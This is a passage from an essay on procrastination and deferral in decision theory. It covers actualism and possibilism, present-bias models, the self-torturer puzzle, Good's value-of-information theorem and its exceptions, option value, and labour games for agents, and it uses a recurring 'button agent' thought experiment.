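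Satisficing can fail if the agent reconsiders at each step. At step 7, pressing the capped button is good enough, but so is the plan to press at step 8. At step 8, the plan to press at step 9 is good enough too. A rule that permits every good enough plan therefore lets the agent postpone pressing forever. The house seller avoids this because her rule is to accept the *first* offer above her price. The button agent needs the same kind of rule, which means pressing at step 7 even though it knows that pressing at step 8 would be slightly better.

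## Predicting whether the future self will act

A rule such as "press the capped button at step 7" works only if the agent at step 7 follows it. The same is true of any plan that leaves something for later, because the agent chooses only what to do now and its later self chooses the rest. An agent deciding whether to defer could assume that its later self will do the best thing it can, since nothing will prevent it, or it could try to predict what its later self will actually do. Moral philosophers have argued over these two approaches since the 1970s, usually with the example of an unreliable professor.

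### Professor Procrastinate

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that he will soon present as a job talk. If she accepts and writes the review, he gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, he asks someone else, gets mediocre comments and receives a second-rate offer. If she accepts and doesn't write the review, he gets no offer. She is able to accept and write it, but if she accepted, she would put it off and never write it, although nothing would force her to put it off. This is one version of a case that Holly Smith first described in 1978 and that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in an influential 1986 paper.

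*Actualists* think the professor should decline. They judge an act by what would happen if the agent did it, including what she would freely do afterwards, and if she accepted, the student would be left with nothing. *Possibilists* think she should accept because accepting is part of the best series of acts she can perform over her life. They agree with actualists about what she can and would do, but they don't think her future failings affect what she ought to do now.

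The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. If the professor accepts, as possibilism says she ought to, the student ends up without a job. The objection seems even stronger when only the agent's own interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard imagines a woman who is afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and use it, but if she bought one, she wouldn't board the plane. Possibilism implies that she should buy the ticket anyway, which is hard to believe.

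Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional obligation. She ought to buy the ticket and fly, but *given that* she won't fly, she ought not to buy it. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, makes a similar point about a friend who knows the professor well and advises her to decline. He accepts that the friend should give this advice but thinks it is false. He compares the friend to someone directing a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

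Actualism seems to excuse people too easily. The professor escapes a duty to help the student merely because she is unreliable, and she would escape it even if she were unreliable on purpose. In a more extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, yet actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

Jackson and Pargetter's own version of actualism softens this result by saying that the professor ought to decline, and also that she ought to accept and write the review. She can't do both, which seems to refute their view. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply, which is that she ought to decline only because she wouldn't write the review. If she did accept and write it, that reason would disappear, and she would have done everything she ought. They explain the two verdicts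 as answers to different questions. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they say that the right set of options depends on which question one wants to answer. Asking whether she should accept or decline involves different options from asking what she should do over the whole month. This defence requires them to give up the principle that someone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A.

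*Securitism*, a position between actualism and possibilism, holds that what an agent should do depends on what she can make sure of now. Suppose the professor would neglect the review only because she would accept without meaning to write it, and that she would write it if she sincerely decided to today. Securitists say that in this case she should accept and decide to write. But if no decision she could make today would get the review written, they treat her later neglect as a fixed fact, like another person's behaviour, and say she should decline. Doug Portmore, who defends the view, adds that the attitudes she needs must be reasonable. If someone could make sure of eating a healthy dinner only by convincing himself, absurdly, that his life depended on it, the healthy dinner isn't one of his present options.

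Securitism still excuses an agent whose character is so bad that no present decision would help. Timmerman, who developed a hybrid view with Yishai Cohen, uses a separate practical "ought" for this situation, one that takes the agent's failings into account. In this sense, she sometimes ought to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later.

For an agent that has to decide whether to defer, the securitist has the better answer. The possibilist's judgement may be the right basis for blaming the professor, but even possibilists say she should decline given that she won't write the review, and that is the question she faces. The button problem also supports the securitist, though none of these philosophers discuss it. Waiting now and pressing later is one of the best plans available to the button agent, so a possibilist has to permit waiting at every step. The agent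 could therefore wait forever without ever making a choice that possibilism forbids. An actualist would ask what the agent will do if it waits now. Because it does the same thing at every step, it will wait again, so it should press now.

These views assume there is a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* proposes a solution for people who think freedom requires an open future. In practice she would have to rely on a probability anyway. Suppose a first-rate offer is worth 10, a second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0. If she has a chance p of writing the review, accepting is worth 10p and declining is worth 6, so she should accept only if p is above 0.6.

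### Present bias over four weeks

Present bias could explain why Professor Procrastinate would neglect the review, which her story leaves unexplained. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin model a person who counts today's burdens and benefits in full and multiplies all future ones by the same weight. A weight of 1 means no bias. With a weight of one half, doing an unpleasant task next week seems half as bad as doing it today, but when next week comes, it seems fully bad again.

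In their main example, someone has to write a report for work on one of the next four Saturdays. The report is equally useful whenever she writes it, but writing it means missing that day's film at the local cinema. The films get better each week, and she values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13. She can't commit in advance to a particular Saturday.

An unbiased person compares the four numbers, writes the report in week 1 and misses the film worth 3. The other two people both give future costs a weight of one half, but only one of them foresees that she will still be biased next week. The unaware person expects to weigh the remaining costs equally from next week on, so she always expects to write the report on the next Saturday.

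| Week | Cost of writing now | Expected cost of waiting, if unaware | Expected cost of waiting, if aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (half of 5, in week 2) | 2.5 (half of 5, in week 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (half of 8, in week 3) | 6.5 (half of 13, in week 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (half of 13, in week 4) | 6.5 (half of 13, in week 4) |
| 4 | 13 | Must write | Must write |

For the unaware person, waiting looks cheaper every time. She writes the report in week 4 and misses the best film.

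The aware person works backwards from the deadline. In week 3 she would wait, because 6.5 is less than 8. So if she waits in week 2, she won't write the report until week 4. Since 5 is less than 6.5, she will write it in week 2. In week 1 she can therefore count on her later self to write it the next week, and she waits. The unaware person reasons differently only in week 2, when she wrongly expects to write the report in week 3.

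Even a slight present bias can greatly harm someone who is unaware of it. Suppose a person gives future effort 0.9 times the weight of present effort, and a task takes 5% more effort each week for a year. Doing the task next week always seems to take 0.945 times as much effort as doing it today, so the unaware person waits until the last week, when it takes 12 times as much effort as in week 1. A person aware of her bias does the task in week 1, because she predicts that otherwise she would not do it until week 4.

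But foresight can also make a person give in sooner. O'Donoghue and Rabin change the example so that the person has a free ticket for one of the four films. The unbiased person waits for the best film. The unaware person intends to do the same but gives in at week 3, when a film worth 8 today beats half of 13. The aware person sees the worst film. She knows that she would give in at week 3, so in week 2 waiting would be worth only half of 8 to her, and she would take the film worth 5. In week 1, waiting is therefore worth only half of 5, so she takes the film worth 3.

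### Partial awareness and a choice of tasks

Most people are probably between the two extremes. They know they put things off but underestimate how much. In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin represent this with one number for the weight the person really gives the future and another for the weight she thinks she will give it later. They also drop the deadline and let her choose among several tasks.

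For example, suppose researching how to invest her savings takes a person 30 units of effort and then gains her 2 units a day for many years. Her real weight on the future is 0.9. If she puts the research off for a day, she loses 2 units, and the total of 32 seems like 28.8, which is less than 30. If she puts it off for two days, the total of 34 seems like 30.6, which is more than 30. So she will accept a delay of one day but not two.

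If she thinks her later weight will be 0.95, she expects her later self to reject even a one-day delay, because 0.95 × 32 is 30.4. She is always sure she will do the research tomorrow, so she never does it. If she thinks her later weight will be 0.92, she expects her later self to accept a delay of one day but not two, so she expects to be ready to work only every other day. When one of those days comes, skipping it would mean a two-day delay, so she does the research. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in any situation, a person needs some minimum degree of unawareness to procrastinate severely, but that any degree of unawareness, however slight, is enough in some situation.

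Having a better option can leave her worse off. Suppose she could also follow a friend's tip, which takes 5 units of effort and gains 1 unit a day. If this were her only option, she would follow it at once, because waiting a day would seem to her like a loss of 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 units, which is more than the 5 units of effort it takes now. But the careful research is worth far more over the years, so she plans to do that instead. If she thinks her later weight will be 0.95, she puts off the research every day and never invests the money.

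She picks a task by its long-run value, but whether she starts today depends on how its effort compares with the small loss from one more day's delay. Important goals can therefore be especially easy to put off. If she needed the money back in 20 days, the research would earn her 40 for 30 units of effort and the tip would earn her 20 for 5, so she would follow the tip immediately. When she can leave the money invested for decades, she makes an ambitious plan and never carries it out. This happens only to someone who is biased, is at least partly unaware of it, and has more than one option. If any one of these conditions is missing, higher stakes make her more likely to act.

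Every broken plan gives her evidence about her later self, but Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, show that she may procrastinate about learning too. In their model, she can find out exactly how biased she is by spending one period thinking about it instead of doing the task. She can put this off even if learning requires nothing else of her, because it would change what she does later, which could mean a burden she would rather postpone, and she is optimistic that she will learn and finish the task soon anyway.

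Their example is a school leaver who would be better off starting an apprenticeship now if she knew how biased she was. She doesn't know, so she plans to go to university next year, postpones it again when next year comes, and may never get any further education. The result for free learning requires her future selves to disagree with each other about how to weigh two later dates, which doesn't happen in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model because it uses a single weight. The result also assumes that she doesn't automatically update her beliefs when she breaks a plan, which is a strong assumption if she has already broken dozens of plans.

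### How people spread their work over a week

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Dynamic Nature of Procrastination*, looked at people's progress throughout a task instead of only at when they finished. They gave 611 participants a week to complete a self-paced online reading task made up of many small units. They then fitted two models to each person's progress, both of which treat it as a series of decisions about whether to work now or later and, if now, how much.

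In the normative model, the person calculates the value of making progress with the Bellman equation from dynamic programming. In the roll-out model, the person estimates this value by simulating their future work. The roll-out model fitted the data much better. Zhang and colleagues take this as some evidence that people don't behave rationally in this task and that they simulate their future progress. The comparison covers only these two models, so another might fit better still. But if people do decide by simulating their future work, their mistakes will depend on what they imagine their later selves doing, as with the unaware person at the cinema.

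Present bias also leaves much about procrastination unexplained. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* lists three things that discounting models struggle to explain: which tasks people put off, why putting them off often feels bad, and when they finally start. In its alternative model, slow progress on a task is evidence of incompetence, and people dislike getting such evidence. They may avoid working hard so that a poor result is weaker evidence of low ability. The model reproduces typical patterns of procrastination, which shows that this motive could produce them but not how often it does.

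### The unaware person and the button agent

The unaware person and the button agent both wait because they expect a later self to act, and that later self waits for the same reason. Without a deadline, either of them can wait forever. But they make different mistakes. The unaware person is wrong about her own preferences, because in week 1 she wrongly believes that she will weigh all costs evenly next week. If someone convinced her that she would still be biased, she would write the report in week 2.

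The same correction wouldn't help the button agent. It already knows that its successor has the same goal and runs the same program, and it uses this to argue for waiting. Its mistake is to rely on a proof whose soundness depends on that of a later proof, and so on without end. A deadline makes the agent's reasoning correct, and it loses nothing by waiting. The unaware person still waits until the last moment, when doing the report is most burdensome.

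In *Rational procrastination*, Schwarz describes Professor Procrastinate, who has to make an unpleasant phone call but would rather play a computer game, and who cares more about pleasure now than pleasure later. He should play now if he predicts that his later self will call, but he should call now if he predicts that his later self never will, because a few unpleasant minutes are better than feeling guilty for the rest of the year. But his later self will be in the same position and think the same way. When he reaches for the phone, this is evidence that his later self would call too, so he might as well play. Once he goes back to his game, this is evidence that his later self will also play, so he should call.

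Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause, gives the professor no stable answer. Under evidential decision theory, he evaluates an act by what he should expect if he learned he had chosen it. He therefore compares always calling with never calling, and should call. The button agents in the version where pressing carries a penalty of 0.03 face a similar choice, but they wait without wavering. They remain certain that a later agent will press because none treats its own waiting as evidence about what the others will do.

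Causal and evidential decision theory disagree more sharply about a task that takes several days. Schwarz's professor also has a book to review. If his later selves won't work on it, starting today is pointless, and if they will, he can leave it all to them. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the game either way. Evidential decision theory still recommends starting, because a day's work now is evidence of more work later. A critic can object that the professor's choice today doesn't cause his later selves to work, and his record suggests they won't.

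### Prediction, outside supports and resolve

Philosophers call a choice sophisticated when a person makes it by taking into account what she predicts she will choose later. Choosing this way kept the aware person from missing the best film, but it also led her to waste her free ticket. A sophisticated chooser takes her later self's behaviour as given, so the best option available to her is sometimes still poor.

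One remedy is to change what the later self will want or be able to do. In week 1, the aware person with the free ticket would give it to a friend to keep until week 4, because half of 13 is more than 3. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without steering towards them. Chrisoula Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) gives the example of a savings scheme that takes a share of each month's pay and requires a month's notice to leave. The notice period helps by separating the decision to stop saving from the pleasure of spending the money. Schwarz's professor could bet a colleague that he will make the phone call by four o'clock, then play his game until the bet makes calling the better choice.

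Heath and Anderson, in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, think such arrangements are central to self-control. They compare willpower to arithmetic. Most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads but can easily do it with pencil and paper, because they no longer have to remember the intermediate results. Similarly, many self-controlled people have organised their lives so that they rarely need much willpower. They point out that only 15 to 20% of adults describe themselves as chronic procrastinators, fewer than one might expect from the psychological research on discounting. They explain this by the support people get from their surroundings, and they worry that societies are dismantling some of it.

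These supports take time, effort and money to arrange. They also appeal only to people who know they need them. The unaware person at the cinema wouldn't bind herself, because she expects to behave well next week. Heath and Anderson partly address this problem by including public supports that people haven't chosen, but then somebody else has to decide what those people should do. And in some situations, such as Eve's with Satan's apple, people have no way to bind themselves.

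Edward McClennen and David Gauthier think a rational agent often needs no outside help because she can stick to her plan. On their view, being rational means following the *way of deliberating* that serves one's concerns best, rather than always choosing the act that serves them best at that moment. This way of deliberating includes some resoluteness. A resolute person with the free ticket would decide in week 1 to wait for the best film and keep to this decision in week 3, even though she preferred that day's film.

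In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, which will already be in your account. But you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, so it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to. Gauthier and McClennen say that a resolute person can form the intention and get the million, and is then rationally required to drink the toxin. Their critics find this absurd because by then drinking it would only make the person ill.

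Michael Bratman also thinks plans give us reasons, but he puts more weight on how the agent will see things afterwards. He says there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and that an agent should usually avoid changing a plan in ways she will later regret. Someone who keeps giving up her plan to save for retirement will regret it when she is old, so she should keep saving even when she would rather spend. Avoiding regret is not a reason to drink the toxin, since a person who keeps the money and avoids the illness has nothing to regret.

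Bratman's condition doesn't obviously help the button agent. The agent never looks back on a completed plan and sees that it has failed, because it could still press later. Resoluteness helps only if the plan names a step, such as step 5, because an agent that resolves to press "at some point" can put off pressing forever without breaking its resolution.

### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's 1993 puzzle of the self-torturer tests these remedies on an agent who has neither present bias nor false beliefs. A man wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each setting delivers slightly more current than the last, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones cause excruciating pain. Once a week he may try all the settings and then decide whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently return to a lower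 setting.

At every setting he prefers to move up, since he gets the money and feels no worse. But he would much rather be at setting 0 with nothing than at setting 1,000 with $10 million. His preferences therefore form a loop, whereas with the growing and capped buttons each later press was better than all the earlier ones. If he follows his preference every week, he ends up in agony. Quinn thought most people were in a similar position. For instance, one more bite gives them pleasure and makes no visible difference to their weight, but many bites do.

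Sophisticated choice can save him if the device has a highest setting. Suppose he would rather stay where he is than end up more than 300 settings higher, but otherwise prefers the extra money. From setting 700 or above, he would go on to 1,000. At 699 he would stop, because 1,000 is 301 settings higher. By the same reasoning, he would stop at 398 to avoid ending up at 699, and at 97 to avoid ending up at 398. Starting from 0, he goes up to 97 and stops there with $970,000. This is a good result, but it depends, oddly, on how many settings the device has. With 50 more, he would stop at 147 instead, although nothing about the first few hundred settings would have changed. If there were no highest setting, he would have nowhere to start the calculation.

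Bratman thinks the self-torturer should choose a reasonable setting in advance and stay there, because he can foresee that repeatedly changing his plan will take him to a setting he regrets. Andreou's encyclopedia entry uses the case to argue that preference loops can be understandable, but that acting on them step by step can be far from sensible. She sees the same structure in self-destructive addiction and in environmental damage, where no single act makes a noticeable difference. In later work, she adds that an agent should consider more than his preferences between pairs of options. He also judges some outcomes acceptable and others unacceptable, and he should make sure he stops while the outcome is still acceptable, even though the next setting always looks better.

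Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that a plan or resoluteness is needed. They think the problem comes from vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion. Suppose you take a break from writing an important memo and start browsing the web. No single extra second of browsing will prevent you from finishing the memo, but too many will. Since you don't have to stop at any particular second, you don't need to pick one in advance. You only need to stop early enough to finish the memo, and your project of finishing it permits you to stop even when browsing for another second would have been slightly better.

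This is a plausible account of how people manage without detailed plans, but permission to stop does not ensure that you will. At each second you can leave stopping to your later self, who will have the same permission and the same reason to browse a little longer. By this account, you have gone wrong if you never finish the memo. To avoid that, you still have to predict whether your later self will stop, and if you think it won't, you have to stop now.

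## What waiting can gain

An agent that can rely on its later self still needs a reason to defer the action. Professor Procrastinate should accept the review only if she is more than 60% likely to write it, and a similar calculation shows whether a particular deferral is worthwhile.

### A test for one deferral

An agent should wait if

(chance that the later self acts) × (expected value of its choice) − (cost of delay) > (value of acting now).

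The agent values the later choice by its present goals and probabilities, and assigns a value of 0 to a later self that does nothing. The later choice can be better because the later self knows more, has more skill or resources, has to give up less to act, or still has an option that acting now would have used up.

Suppose a landowner can drain a marsh and farm it. Draining is irreversible, and the farm will either gain her 100 or lose her 60, with equal chances. Draining now is therefore worth 20. If she waits a season, she loses 5 but gets a soil survey that settles the question. She will then drain the marsh only in the good case, which is worth 50 on average. If she is 90% likely to follow through, waiting is worth

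0.9 × 50 − 5 = 40.

The break-even chance is 50%, because 0.5 × 50 − 5 = 20.

A less reliable survey makes waiting less attractive. The table keeps the 90% chance of follow-through and the delay cost of 5.

| Chance that the survey is right | Value of the later choice | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 40 |
| 80% | 34 | 25.6 |
| 70% | 26 | 18.4 |
| 60% | 20 | 13 |

With a 70% survey, she should drain now. Even a free 60% survey would be useless. Draining would still be worth 4 on average after a bad result, so she would drain either way.

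The simple formula also assumes that the later self can fail only by doing nothing. If she would instead lapse by draining the marsh without reading the survey, a lapse is worth 20 and waiting is worth 42. If she would misread the survey and drain only in the bad case, a lapse is worth −30 and waiting is worth 37. In general, she should weight the value of each thing her later self might do by its probability.

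In the button problem, a press is worth 1 now and 1 later, so waiting is better only if

(chance that the successor presses) × 1 − (cost of delay) > 1.

Waiting can't be better than pressing now, since the chance that the successor presses is at most 1 and the cost of waiting is at least 0. This holds whether or not the successor will press, so the agent doesn't have to settle that circular question. If waiting carries any cost or risk, pressing now is strictly better. The earlier agents waited because their rule allowed waiting when the two options were equally good.

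The test covers a single deferral. With the growing button, an agent passes the test at every step and never presses if it simply assumes that its later self will press. The agent has to estimate the chance of a press by predicting what its later selves will actually do.

### More skill or a lower cost

To see how much a more capable later self is worth, suppose an agent must choose between a good option worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. Its odds of choosing the good one are e^α to 1, where α measures its skill. Each agent can choose for itself or hand the choice to a successor whose α is 2 higher.

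| Skill α | Chance of choosing well | Gain from handing over once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.222 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.041 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.006 |

If a handover reduces the payoff by 0.05, the first agent should hand over and the second should choose for itself. The chance of choosing well can't exceed 100%, so the gain from another handover eventually falls below any fixed reduction. If handovers don't reduce the payoff, every agent has a reason to hand over, and the problem becomes another version of the capped button.

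The successor's skill is valuable to the first agent only if the successor uses it for the same goal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the successor wants the opposite. The chance of a good choice then falls from 95% to 86%, which is still better than the first agent's own 73%. If the chance of an opposed successor is above about 24%, the first agent should make the choice itself, even if the handover loses nothing.

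Waiting can also make sense because the same task will be easier later. In Rabin and O'Donoghue's *Incentives for Procrastinators*, the cost of a task varies at random, so efficiency requires waiting while the cost is high. Suppose a task is worth 10 and takes either 2 or 8 units of effort each day, with equal chances, and each day's delay loses 1. On a hard day, doing the task is worth 2. Waiting for an easy day is worth W, where

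W = −1 + ½ × 8 + ½ × W, so W = 6.

She should therefore wait on a hard day. On an easy day, the task is worth 8 immediately, so she should do it. This rule allows any number of delays, but the chance that they go on forever is zero.

An employer who can't see how hard the task would be each day may find it difficult to tell this kind of waiting from procrastination. According to Rabin and O'Donoghue, an employer who knows how likely the task is to be easy or hard on a given day can always get it done efficiently. If only the worker knows this, the employer can still get efficient results from workers whose preferences are consistent over time, but often can't from procrastinators. The best incentives for procrastinators typically involve a punishment for delay that increases over time.

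In *Procrastination in Rational Agents*, Zhang and Ma (2019) find a reason to wait even when the disutility of effort follows the same rule every day. In one of their examples, doing a whole task in one day has a disutility of 0.4, while doing half on each of two days has a total of 0.57, because the first bit of effort each day adds the most. The agent should therefore do everything in one day. If the reward comes only after the deadline, it should wait until the last day, because it discounts future effort and gains nothing by finishing early. If it gets rewards as it makes progress, it should work on the first day.

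Waiting can also remove the later self's reason to act. Zhang and Ma describe a perfectionist who gets little from unfinished work and finds long days disproportionately tiring. In one case, if fewer than four days remain, her best choice is not to start. If she waits that long, she can't count on her later self to do the task, even if that self is rational.

### Good's theorem on free information

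The landowner paid 5 for her survey. When information is free, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting it before deciding, as I. J. Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 article by Hosiasson.

The marsh shows how the proof works.

| Choice | Good soil | Bad soil | Average |
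|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best for each soil | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Without the survey, the landowner has to pick one row and gets its average, so the most she can expect is 20. With a free and perfect survey, she can pick the best entry in each column and expects 50. For any set of acts A and possible findings E, the general statement is

max over A of Σ P(E) × EU(A given E) ≤ Σ P(E) × [max over A of EU(A given E)].

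The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of learning before choosing. The right side can't be smaller, because an informed agent could ignore the findings and choose the act it would have chosen without them. The two sides are equal only if some act is best whatever the agent learns, as with the 60% survey.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility and has precise probabilities.
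- The information is true, and getting it changes neither the available acts nor the value of any outcome.
- The facts that determine the outcome don't depend on what the agent does, including whether it looks.
- The agent is certain that it will respond rationally. It will update by conditionalisation, which means that after learning E it will adopt the probabilities it previously had given E, and it will then choose the best act.

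Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to uncertain evidence. Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016) shows that the result doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide.

In the test for deferral, the theorem covers the case where the later self is certain to choose well and delay carries no penalty. Even then, it doesn't justify waiting for information again and again. Suppose a coin favours one side, landing on it 60% of the time, and an agent earns 1 by correctly guessing which side, after watching as many tosses as it likes. Its chance of guessing correctly is 60% after one toss, 64.8% after three and 68.3% after five, and keeps rising towards 100%. Two more tosses always improve its chance, so an agent that always waits for them never guesses and earns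 nothing.

### When free information does harm

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* focuses on the assumption that the agent is certain it will respond rationally. In the paper's example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and she may watch the first toss before deciding. If it lands heads, she should be two-thirds confident that the second will too. She can then choose between a moderate bet, which wins or loses $1, and a wild one, which wins $2 or loses $10. On average, the moderate bet gains a third of a dollar and the wild one loses $2.

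But Ann thinks she might overreact and become so confident that she would take the wild bet. (Neth sets her inflated confidence at 90%, where the two bets are exactly tied, so it has to be slightly higher.) If the chance of overreacting is ε, watching the first toss is worth

⅓ × (1 − ε) − 2ε.

Betting without watching is worth 0 at best, so Ann should refuse to watch if ε is more than 1/7. Refusing is rational if she thinks she is likely enough to overreact, whether or not she actually would. People who know about their own biases often have good evidence that they are likely to overreact. Neth suggests that this explains why some people decline medical tests or avoid checking their investments every day.

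Neth also proves that any doubt about updating makes free information harmful in some possible decision. The proof assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to which act is best. Under the same assumption, such doubt never makes information more valuable. A slightly doubtful agent should still accept free information in some decisions. For example, Ann should watch the toss if ε is 5%. Neth adds that Good's argument doesn't work when one person decides whether somebody else should learn more before choosing. An agent whose successor has different beliefs or goals is in a similar position.

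Information can be harmful even if the later self is certain to be rational. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a plot summary first would spoil the novel and so change the value of one of her options.

In another of his cases, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence, and puts $1 in that box. Somebody then offers you a note that is 90% likely to name the box with the dollar. You can expect to get the dollar if you don't read the note, but only 90 cents if you do, because you will follow it.

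Schwarz's verdict on the boxes assumes causal decision theory, but evidential decision theory has exceptions too. In Newcomb's problem, a clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1 million only if a reliable predictor expected you to take only the opaque box. Suppose you may look inside the opaque box first, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. If you look, you will want both boxes whatever you see, so looking is strong evidence that the predictor left the opaque box empty. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends refusing to look.

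Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, discusses an exception in which the agent can't tell exactly what its evidence is. A clock has one hand, which points to 1, 2, 3 or 4 on an unmarked dial. From a distance, a glance reveals only that the hand is at its true position or at one of the two next to it. You may bet that the position is even or that it is odd, and you win 40 cents if you are right and lose 60 if you are wrong. If the hand is at 1, a glance leaves 4, 1 and 2. Two of the three are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same happens at every position, so you do better not to look. (If you could tell that your evidence was "4, 1 or 2", you could work out that the hand was at 1.)

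The theorem can also fail for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Ye's example uses two lotteries with three possible results:

| Lottery | Result 1 (chance 1/6) | Result 2 (chance 1/3) | Result 3 (chance 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | −1 | 4 | 0 |

By one standard formula for weighting risk, a cautious agent values the first lottery at 0.28 and the second at 0.14. If it learned that result 3 had been ruled out, it would switch to the second, which it would then value at 1.22, compared with 1.11 for the first. Result 3 pays 0 in both lotteries, so an agent that checks whether it has been ruled out and then follows its new preference gets the same as if it had chosen the second lottery at the start. The agent therefore prefers to choose the first lottery without checking.

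This agent could look safely if it could resolve to keep the first lottery whatever it learned. Ye uses this idea to replace Good's principle with one for resolute agents. More evidence adds plans, including ones that adapt to the findings, and removes none. An agent that is certain to follow the plan it judged best beforehand therefore can't expect to lose by learning more, even if it weights risk or can't identify its own evidence. But the principle requires the agent to be certain that it will keep to its plan, and Ann can't be certain of that.

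### Keeping an option open

Economists have studied the marsh problem since the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be in its natural state. Henry considered the same question that year. Someone who ignores the chance of learning more underestimates the value of preserving the land. The amount of this underestimate is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

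Suppose the landowner is certain to follow through. If she ignored the survey, waiting would only mean taking the same gamble a season later, worth 20 − 5 = 15. With the survey, waiting is worth 50 − 5 = 45. The quasi-option value is the difference, 30. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because the calculation uses only averages.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment presents a similar idea in financial terms. A firm that can invest now or later holds something like a financial option, which it gives up by investing. A project therefore has to be worth more than that option, which is a stricter test than making a profit on average. If the landowner had to drain now or never, the opportunity would be worth 20. Being able to wait raises that to 45, so by this measure the option to wait is worth 25.

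Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how the two concepts are related. In the marsh example they differ by the delay cost of 5, because Dixit and Pindyck's measure includes every effect of being able to wait, while Arrow and Fisher's includes only the effect of learning.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value is also distinct from the value of information, although the two are easy to confuse and one sets a bound on the other. The prospect of a survey is worth 25 to the landowner, who would otherwise drain the marsh now for 20, and 30 to somebody who has already decided to wait. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions need modification if development isn't all-or-nothing, for example if she can drain part of the marsh.

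The OECD lists three requirements for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The next table shows the effect of removing them one at a time, with the chance of follow-through back at 90%.

| Situation | Acting now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 40 |
| The farm is certain to gain 100 | 100 | 85 |
| She will learn nothing by waiting | 20 | 13 |
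| The farm will gain 100 or 10, so draining is always right | 55 | 44.5 |
| She can restore the marsh for nothing if the soil is bad | 47 | 40 |

She should drain now in every row but the first. The fourth row shows that learning helps only if it can change her decision. In the last row, she has a 10% chance of failing to restore the marsh when she should, so undoing an act depends on a later self, just as waiting does. If restoring the marsh costs more than about 15.6, waiting is again the better choice.

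Sometimes doing nothing is the irreversible choice. If a species will die out unless a government protects it this year, the government can protect it now and stop later if that turns out to be a mistake, but it can't bring back an extinct species. Option value then favours acting at once. If the money spent on protection can't be recovered, waiting also has some option value.

Waiting has no option value in the button problem, because the agent is certain that it wants the button pressed and will learn nothing that could change its mind.

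### Waiting for somebody else to do the work

Waiting can also save an agent effort if another agent might do the work. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025) study this in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, using *labour games*. A group of agents has T steps to complete U units of work, where U is less than T. At each step, every agent either idles or does one unit, which reduces its payoff by a fixed amount. If the group doesn't finish in time, each agent receives a failure penalty. An agent's *labour capacity* is its failure penalty divided by the payoff it loses per unit of work, so an agent with a capacity of 12 would do up to 12 units to avoid failure.

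An agent on its own finishes the task if its capacity is at least U, and otherwise does nothing. It is indifferent to which steps it works on, just as the button agent is indifferent to when it presses the button. If others might help, it prefers to delay, because they may do units it would otherwise have to do itself. Schiavone and colleagues prove that if an agent has enough capacity and knows nothing about the others' incentives, it idles for the first T − U steps and then works until the end. They call this *critical completion*, because the last unit is done on the last possible step. With 10 units and 14 steps, the agent idles for four steps and then works for ten. If somebody else does two units while it idles, it idles for two more steps.

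While more steps than units of work remain, the agent loses nothing by idling, because it can be sure that its later self will do the work. Once the two numbers are equal, one more idle step would mean failure, so the agent starts. The deadline guarantees that this point arrives, which makes the delay finite. Without a hard deadline it never arrives, and Schiavone and colleagues conclude that the agents put off the task forever. The button agents also try to leave the effort to others in the version where pressing carries a penalty of 0.03. They wait only if they are almost certain that somebody else will press, whereas any chance of help is enough for the labour agents, because they lose nothing by waiting.

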